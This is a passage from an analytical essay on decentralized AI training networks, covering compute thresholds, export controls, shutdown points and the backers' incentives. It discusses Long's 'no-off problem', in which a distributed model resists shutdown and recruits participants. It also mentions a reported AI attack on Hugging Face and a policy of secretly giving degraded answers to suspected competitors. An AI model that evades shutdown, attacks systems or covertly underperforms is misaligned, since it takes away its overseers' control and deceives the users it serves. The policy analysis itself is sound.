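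Getting enough hardware is the harder problem. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest conventional runs. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch calculated that decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, so it considered catching up in the 2020s unlikely.

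Even that may be too optimistic, because the 20-fold figure includes years when the runs were tiny and fast growth was easier. The largest runs grew about eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or nearly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence, but at that rate the networks would not catch up at all.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), Pluralis founder Alexander Long argues that a network which paid its contributors could grow far larger than any single company's cluster. He compares Bitcoin with the 350,000 H100 processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times the roughly 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's processors would use.

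The comparison shows that people will buy a lot of hardware if they expect a profit. But Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that can't train AI models, so a training network would have to attract new investment. Epoch AI compared costs instead, valuing Bitcoin's infrastructure at about $30 billion. That would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run of that size was frontier-scale in 2025, but it is far less than 70 times what one company could do.

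A volunteer network would probably be smaller. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second during the pandemic. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold but only 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's figures don't apply directly to AI training, because it is a very different job.

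Spreading training across many sites also makes the resulting model worse. Epoch AI cites research in which moving from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training computation by a third. It extends that trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that such a network would need about six times as much computation to match a model from a single data centre. If so, a decentralized model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be considerably weaker than the conventional models for which the EU chose that threshold.

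Networks could still cross the legal threshold long before they reach the frontier, because the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances. Training compute would have to grow 21-fold from Covenant-72B's level, which would take about one year at the 20-fold annual rate or two years at the fivefold rate, so a decentralized run could reach the EU threshold in 2027 or early 2028. Such a model would probably be far behind the leading ones and might add little danger. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, which would keep such models below it for a while.

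A model that trails the frontier by three years may still be dangerous if frontier models become dangerous enough. Epoch AI expects better hardware and methods to keep decentralized models from falling very far behind.

Some dangerous models may also need much less computation than a general chatbot. The revoked American order had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. METAGENE-1 was well below it. But a single run on the Covenant network has already used almost five times that threshold, so the size of decentralized runs is little reassurance about biological models.

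### What governments could still control

Developers remain subject to some laws even if they move their data centres, as Weisser rightly says they can. The EU AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever they were trained, so a company that trains in Malaysia must still comply if it wants European customers. Relocated data centres also depend on the same chip suppliers. Ansari notes that very few firms make advanced chips, which lets governments restrict who can buy them.

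American export controls don't stop all restricted chips from reaching China. Weisser repeated a second-hand claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had more than 50,000 H100s despite the controls, though he called the number hard to verify. Ansari agrees that chips get past the controls, since they include no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication training lets a developer spread processors across more locations but doesn't reduce how many it needs. They suggest extending the controls to the networking equipment inside each machine and to the speed of its memory. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of an advanced chip, so it is another obstacle for a group trying to build a powerful network from cheap parts.

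Kryś and colleagues are more worried that decentralized training could make large runs harder to detect, and that some developers might use it to avoid rules. They think cloud companies could reduce this risk by checking their customers' identities and sharing information, but judged in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly.

Governments have trouble measuring conventional training, too. Ansari found that the EU and the United States both relied on developers to report their own computation and had no independent way to check the figures. Software can recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with about 95% accuracy, but it does worse when the work is spread among several providers. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training.

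Chips that count their own operations would be a stronger check. Vitalik Buterin's proposed emergency brake on AI chips would also depend on this kind of new hardware. According to research that Ansari cites, such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The total of five and a half to eight years is at least as long as Epoch's estimate of how soon decentralized training could catch up. A government that waited until a dangerous network existed would probably be too late to build such controls into the network's chips.

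Until then, the most practical approach is to regulate whoever organises a run. Under the Commission's guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider. Nous, Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI all have staff and websites, so a regulator would know whom to contact. Epoch AI claims, more narrowly than Weisser, that decentralized projects limit what regulation can reach "insofar as" enforcement depends on finding large data centres. A rule aimed at the organiser avoids part of that problem, though it would fail against a network without one.

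Multi-site networks owned by large companies are easier to regulate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use hundreds of megawatts, so a government could find it.

Kryś and colleagues also argue that decentralized training could make use of the large amounts of data that hospitals, carmakers and individuals would never hand to an AI company. A network could send the training to the data, so each owner would keep its own records and countries could cooperate without moving data across borders. Any rule that made decentralized training impractical would also prevent these benefits.

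### Long and the no-off problem

Compute thresholds are meant to catch a dangerous model early, but governments may also need to stop one that is already running. This matters most if people lose control of an AI system. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company could at least switch off its own servers, but a decentralized network might have nobody able to shut it down.

Long calls the difficulty of shutting down a decentralized model the "no-off problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the networks he wants to build. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model on a decentralized network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its parts. Stopping it would require them all to withdraw within a short time, and a capable model might persuade new people to join. Long adds that the model could do this without being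 conscious or having goals of its own.

Financial incentives make the problem worse. Long wants contributors to own shares of the model in proportion to the computing power they provide, so a model that becomes powerful also becomes valuable to the people who would have to turn it off. Even if every current owner gave up the income, newcomers would have to refuse it too.

Long nevertheless argues that such networks would reduce risk overall. He makes four main points:

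- Shared ownership would prevent a few companies from controlling a technology that shapes what people learn and believe.
- Companies would have less reason to race if they could build a larger model together than any of them could alone.
- Small countries could own part of a leading model and help decide how it behaves, when they would otherwise depend on one made abroad.
- Everyone could see the training data and methods, so it would be harder to hide harmful behaviour in a model.

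The first and third points are reasonable, although Long concedes that participants with more hardware would have more influence. A rich company could join a network and buy a large share of it. The second point assumes that most developers would join the same network. If several networks competed for contributors, each would have an incentive to train a more profitable model before the others, which is the race he wants to avoid.

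Long overstates the fourth. He says that publishing the methods would remove "this entire risk category", in which he includes dangerous behaviour that emerges in training without anyone noticing. Publication would help people find deliberate sabotage, but it would not remove the risk of unintended behaviour, because researchers who know exactly what data went into a model still can't reliably predict how it will behave.

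### Long's safeguards

Long's main safeguard is to split the model among participants so that a complete copy would never exist in one place. People could then use the model only through the network, and changing it would require its owners' approval. A lone user could not download the model and remove its refusals.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to stop participants from copying the full model. The network repeatedly transforms the parts they hold, so that parts copied at different times don't fit together, while the model as a whole works as before. In one test, making mismatched parts work again took at least 80% as much training as starting from scratch. This is encouraging, but an attacker who could afford to train the model anyway would still save a little by copying it. The scheme also fails if a group collects all the current parts at once.

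This safeguard sets Pluralis apart from Nous and Prime Intellect, because a model that nobody can extract does not have open weights. Long argues that companies can't keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In his system, a student wanting to study the model's internals would need the network's permission, and a hospital could not run a private copy. Nous would have good reason to object, since its case for openness depends on people being able to study models freely and run their own copies.

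If nobody has a full copy of the model, shutting down the network also ends the model, which is not true of a model with published weights. But a shutdown would also make the owners' shares worthless, which gives them a strong reason to keep the network running. The lack of a full copy is therefore a much better safeguard against misuse by outsiders than against a loss of control or misuse by the owners.

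Long also discusses an emergency measure for networks that would check only a sample of participants' work and punish cheats by taking their deposits. If outsiders decided that a training run was dangerous, they could join in large numbers and ruin it by submitting bad work, accepting the loss of their deposits. This would be expensive, and it would become impossible if the network could check all work efficiently. Better protection against saboteurs would thus remove one of the few ways to stop the training from outside. Long says the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting the communications the network relies on.

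None of this is an off switch, and Long, to his credit, is honest about that. But his conclusion that decentralization reduces risk overall depends on how likely a loss of control is, which he does not assess.

### Who can stop the networks today

The existing networks are much easier to stop than the ones Long imagines, because even the largest runs have kept important points of control.

Covenant-72B, by Lidin and colleagues, describes a decentralized training run that might have been stopped at several points. A validator, a program that scores each participant's work, chose whose contributions to use in every round. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. Payments and coordination went through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Whoever ran the validator could probably have halted the run by rejecting all contributions, and Cloudflare could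 at least have interrupted it by closing the accounts.

A later dispute suggests that Bittensor was less decentralized than it seemed. Covenant AI left the network after its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control over it than the public believed. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant said that Bittensor had suspended payments to its projects and taken away its moderation rights. Nobody had independently confirmed these claims when the article appeared. If they are true, one person had considerable power over the system behind the largest decentralized training run. That would conflict with Covenant's ideals, but it could make a shutdown order somewhat easier to enforce.

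Pluralis-8B also relied on a small set of "operator nodes" alongside the 330 contributors' machines. If training can't continue without these nodes, the people who run them can end the training run. Persuading contributors to leave might not stop it. *Agora* reports that in smaller experiments, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in an exchange of updates, but recovered fully once the system dropped the failed machines.

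Nous admitted only approved contributors to the Consilience training run on Psyche, so it could presumably have stopped the run by removing them. Prime Intellect also approved the contributors to INTELLECT-1, which used at most 14 groups of processors at a time. INTELLECT-2 let anyone generate attempts at training problems, but a smaller group of machines used those attempts to update the model, and whoever controlled that group could have stopped the training.

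Neither company is known to have published a procedure for stopping a harmful run, or to have said who would decide that a run was harmful. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous and Weisser have said they want networks that nobody can shut down. Weisser told Labenz that a non-profit foundation would govern Prime Intellect's network, with the company as one contributor among many. The foundation could in principle hold emergency powers, but he did not mention any and said the details were still unsettled.

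The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not fill the gap, because it would not reach either company's training network.

Halting a training run also doesn't remove weights that have already been published. Covenant AI released intermediate versions of its model as well as the final one, so if the run had been halted, others could have continued training from the latest release on their own hardware. For open models, the power to order a shutdown is useful mainly before the weights are published or against a system that needs a very large network to operate.

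The labs could keep the power to shut down a network without giving it to one government or company. They could require agreement from, say, five of seven independent groups in different countries, publish the groups' names, and let contributors replace them by vote. Any such group could still come under political pressure, as Weisser might object. But it is easier to decide who can stop the network while it is small, because adding an off switch later would require the consent of people already making money from it.

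## Are these positions self-serving?

Part-owners of a profitable network have a reason to keep it running, and those of an open-model company have a reason to oppose limits on open models. Prime Intellect sells computing power and software that customers use to adapt open models, and Nous Research sells a hosted version of an agent that often runs on them. It is fair to ask whether the labs' views on risk come from the evidence or from their business interests.

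Critics have mostly asked this about the industry as a whole. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* said in July 2026 that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Chipmakers gain from every extra model, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* was blunter about the companies behind that month's industry letter. It said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "needs open ecosystems" because many small builders need chips everywhere, and that Meta's open models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business.

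The prediction is imperfect, because OpenAI and Google signed the letter too, though they offer mostly closed models. Mike Masnick points out in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that they signed only after coverage had focused on their absence. Reputation evidently matters as well as revenue, and signing a letter requires little of a company.

Nobody prominent seems to have accused Nous or Prime Intellect by name of holding their views for profit, so any argument that they do has to start from their finances.

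### Who pays for the labs

| Date | Lab | Amount | Main backers | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Nous Research | $5.2 million | Distributed Global, OSS Capital | |
| April 2024 | Prime Intellect | $5.5 million | Distributed Global, CoinFund | |
| February 2025 | Prime Intellect | $15 million | Founders Fund | |
| By April 2025 | Nous Research | About $15 million more | Delphi Ventures, North Island Ventures | |
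| April 2025 | Nous Research | $50 million | Paradigm | $1 billion, for a future token |
| July 2026 | Prime Intellect | $130 million | Radical Ventures, Nvidia, Intel, Dell | $1 billion |
| October 2026 | Nous Research | $90 million | Robot Ventures, Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung | $1.5 billion |

The early money came largely from cryptocurrency investors. The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round* lists a co-founder of Solana, the blockchain Nous uses, among Nous's first backers. It also mentions a grant from Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, though its only source for the grant is a LinkedIn post. Rowe names a similar group of investors in Prime Intellect's first round.

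Paradigm's 2025 investment in Nous is the most interesting because it used a token valuation, which is the price of one unit of a planned digital currency multiplied by the number of units. Shareholders gain if the company does well by any route, but token holders depend on demand for the network's currency. A law that hindered decentralized training would therefore hurt token holders more directly than shareholders. Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that Nous hadn't decided whether to pay contributors in its own token or in Solana's, and it is unclear whether Nous still plans a token of its own.

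By 2026 chipmakers were investing too. Nvidia has invested in both labs and organised the July letter that both signed. Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) reported Nvidia's investment in Prime Intellect about two weeks before the letter appeared, and its investment in Nous became public in October. The timing looks bad, but both labs had opposed restrictions on open models long before Nvidia invested in them.

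Nous now has a political connection too. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* lists 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, among the October investors. Nous warned in its 2024 essay that the larger a company is, "the more entwined with politicians it becomes." Nous itself now fits that description, although a small stake doesn't give the president's family control of the company.

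Prime Intellect has more to lose from restrictions than Nous does. In the announcement that Intel Capital republished, it claims over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualized revenue (its current pace of sales extended over a year). SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) explains that developers often customize an existing open model instead of training one from scratch, and that Prime Intellect's platform specializes in this. If other companies stopped publishing good models, its customers would have much less to customize.

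In mid-September, Nous was earning about $36 million a year and expected to pass $100 million before the end of 2026, according to Cadena 3. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) reports that Nous's hosted plans cost $20 to $200 a month. Hermes Agent lets users pick their model, so Nous could keep selling it even if good open models disappeared, though its users would probably pay more.

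Low refusal rates are also a selling point for the Hermes models, so RefusalBench advertises the models as well as measuring refusals. But Nous's incentive to promote low refusal rates may be weakening. Dina reports that the October money will pay for Hermes for Businesses, which Nous promotes on choice of model, privacy and companies' ownership of their own knowledge. Some business customers would probably pay extra for an agent that refuses harmful requests, such as a request to email a bank's customer list to a stranger.

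### The same charge against closed labs

In 2024, Nous Research wrote that many people who want to restrict open AI "benefit personally when the freedom of others is constrained", perhaps without noticing their bias. It said that regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, can be "intentional or not". But it also accused parts of the industry of deliberately causing confusion, without naming any company. Nous knew that it stood to gain from its own advice, because it said that distributed training threatens the partnerships between data centres and closed labs and opens "new markets".

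David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks argues that testing and approval would create long queues and handicap America against China. He also thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralize, which is close to what Nous and Prime Intellect believe.

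Amodei denies that his positions are self-serving. He wrote on Anthropic's website in July that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal." In August he added that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to the exemptions in laws it had supported.

The exemptions are good evidence that Amodei's position isn't self-serving. Suppose safety testing costs $5 million per model. Testing one model would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Kahn puts at $65 billion, but about 14% of Nous's revenue. Without an exemption, the rule would favour Anthropic, whatever Amodei intended. Under a $500 million revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53, neither Nous nor Prime Intellect would pay anything.

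Amodei's other proposals are easier to explain by self-interest. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and both would slow the Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with his. AI Central's *Cui Bono* argues that these measures protect the investment needed to train frontier models. Anthropic's conduct is stronger evidence of self-interest than his proposals are. The policy Konwinski criticised, which allowed Anthropic to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor, was aimed at competition rather than dangerous users.

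Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food and labour rules. Although chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, he thinks the public is better off with the rules. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulator would cripple the industry, but it doesn't address Nous's greater worry about who would control the regulator.

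Vincent Weisser wants stricter regulation of closed models than of open ones. That would burden the biggest rivals of his company, Prime Intellect, and largely spare Prime Intellect itself. If Amodei's proposals are suspicious because they suit Anthropic, Weisser's is at least as suspicious, since Amodei's testing rule would apply to Anthropic's models as well.

### When a motive matters

Nvidia profits when people hear the argument about defenders, but that isn't evidence against it. Hugging Face did need a model that it could run on its own machines after the July attack. Similarly, a company that makes smoke alarms profits when people are afraid of fire, but you can look up how often houses burn down.

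The beliefs may also have come before the money. Nous's founders were modifying models as volunteers in 2022, before they had investors. But investors can choose to fund sincere people whose beliefs suit them. Those people then hire staff, publish more and get invited to sign letters. Public debate can lean towards the investors' interests without anybody lying. This could happen just as easily when investors fund closed-lab founders who worry about AI risk.

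A motive should lower trust when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Imagine a lab that profits from releasing models. It would call a model safe 95% of the time if the model really was safe, and 90% of the time if it was dangerous. Somebody who started out thinking that the two were equally likely should, after hearing the lab's assurance, put the chance that the model is safe at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

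The assurance is worth almost nothing. Now suppose that the lab would admit to a problem 30% of the time if the model was dangerous, and raise a false alarm 2% of the time if it was safe. After an admission, the same person should put the chance of danger at

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 94%.

I made these numbers up to show the difference, and real ones would be hard to estimate.

Alexander Long's description of the no-off problem deserves more weight than his assurance that decentralized networks reduce risk overall, because he had an obvious reason to give the assurance and to keep quiet about the problem.

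Some of the labs' claims do rest on their own word. Nous says Hermes Agent accounts for about 2.5% of the world's token use, an internal estimate that outsiders can't check. Prime Intellect says its customer Ramp used its platform to train a model that beat Anthropic's Opus at searching spreadsheets. These are ordinary commercial boasts and do no harm if they are exaggerated. But a lab's claim that its model can't help anyone make a weapon would need outside testing, as does Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 falls short of the company's second danger level.

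Omissions are another reason for caution. The July letter, for example, leaves out biology, where the case for wide access is weakest. Advocates usually choose their best examples, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but readers should look for the missing evidence before accepting the conclusion.

### Have the labs ever acted against their interests?

| Test | Nous Research | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|
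| Acted against its commercial interest | Unclear: gives away its agent, which also attracts customers | Unclear: gives away training software, which also attracts customers |
| Withheld a model because of risk | No known case | No known case |
| Published tests for dangerous abilities | None known | None known for INTELLECT, though the METAGENE-1 team assessed misuse |
| Backed a binding rule | Quesnelle proposed liability for people who deploy AI | Weisser proposed stricter rules for closed models |
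| Changed its view of risk after new evidence | No clear case | No clear case |

Both generosity and self-interest are reasons for Nous to give Hermes Agent away. People have cloned it more than 24 million times, by Nous's count, and most of them presumably pay nothing, so giving it away is a sacrifice in one sense. But free software is also a common way to find paying customers.

The clearest statement either lab has made against its own interest is in the METAGENE-1 paper, which a Prime Intellect founder co-wrote. The paper says developers should assess whether to release larger models at all. Following that advice could one day stop a release, but so far it has not required the company to give anything up.

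Quesnelle's "dog rule" would make people responsible for the AI they deploy. When he proposed it in March 2025, that responsibility would have fallen mostly on Nous's users. Nous now hosts Hermes for paying customers, so a court might decide that Nous is the one deploying it. If Quesnelle supported a bill containing the rule today, that would be good evidence that he means it, and stronger evidence than his original proposal.

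Both labs could also publish tests for dangerous abilities. Nous Research recently trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to reinforce "Western values" and measured the result with 803 prompts, so it can design and run a large evaluation. The project is somewhat inconsistent with neutral alignment, since Nous chose the values. It may have been only an experiment, but the model would also appeal to customers who like cheap Chinese models and distrust their politics.

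Malhotra told Schwartz that the founders had hesitated to use a blockchain until their research on distributed training succeeded. They changed their view in response to new evidence, but the change concerned engineering and also made the company more attractive to cryptocurrency investors. The July letter's admission of risk is more relevant, but signing it may not reflect a change of mind.

Public records can't settle several of these tests. A lab that trained a dangerous model and deleted it might not tell anyone. It could also have privately run hazard tests, turned away a worrying customer or lobbied for a law. Support for a bill and published test results have to be public to count, so their absence is more informative.

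Even so, neither lab has yet had to decide whether to release a model that is both valuable and dangerous, which would be the real test of its position. Their models have trailed the frontier, and withholding one would have protected very few people.

### Open in name

A separate criticism is that "open" and "decentralized" companies exaggerate how much power they give away. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 *Nature* article, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They accept that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend AI. But building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data, labour and software frameworks, which large companies dominate. They conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power, and that companies can use talk of openness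 to influence regulation in their favour.

The critics mainly target large companies such as Meta, and some of their criticism doesn't fit the smaller labs. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-3's training data and software as well as its weights, and Weisser shares the critics' concern about who controls the infrastructure. Amodei has made the related point, for a different purpose, that open models only partly address concentrated power because people still need computing power to train and run them.

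The criticism is more damaging on ownership. Prime Intellect is not known to have given INTELLECT-1's contributors the shared ownership and collective governance it promised in 2024. Its investors own stakes in the company, and its customers own the models they train. Thousands of customers with their own models are a kind of decentralization, as Weisser could reply, but owning a good spreadsheet-search model gives a company no say over frontier AI.

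Malhotra described payment for contributors' idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction". This honest description suggests that contributors would be suppliers more than owners. Tokens could give them votes, but if votes depended on holdings, early investors could easily outvote people who had lent the network a few processors. Neither lab has published how the tokens would be distributed.

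The sharpest accusation by name came from inside the field and was about Bittensor, not Nous or Prime Intellect. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Sam Dare called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15* reports that he also accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of selling large amounts of the network's token, TAO, to put pressure on Covenant. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denied that he could suspend emissions, the new tokens that pay projects on the network. His denial could be true even if Dare is right about who controls the rest of the network.

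Both men had money at stake, so neither is an ideal source. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the market reacted with a 15% fall in TAO, which then partly recovered. Anyone who holds a network's tokens can lose money by pointing out that a few people control it, so praise from token holders is weak evidence that a network is decentralized.

Nous's best reply on control is that it released Hermes Agent under the MIT licence, which lets anyone keep, change and share the code. If its new investors pushed it to close the product, users could keep using the last open version, a protection that customers of a closed company don't have. Nous also promised that its work would stay open when it announced the October funding.

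The licence protects only what Nous has already published. Neither lab is known to be bound to release its next model, and both will be more tempted to keep models private as training becomes more expensive. If Long is right that companies can't keep giving away expensive models, the profit motive that critics blame for too much openness could eventually lead these labs to publish less.
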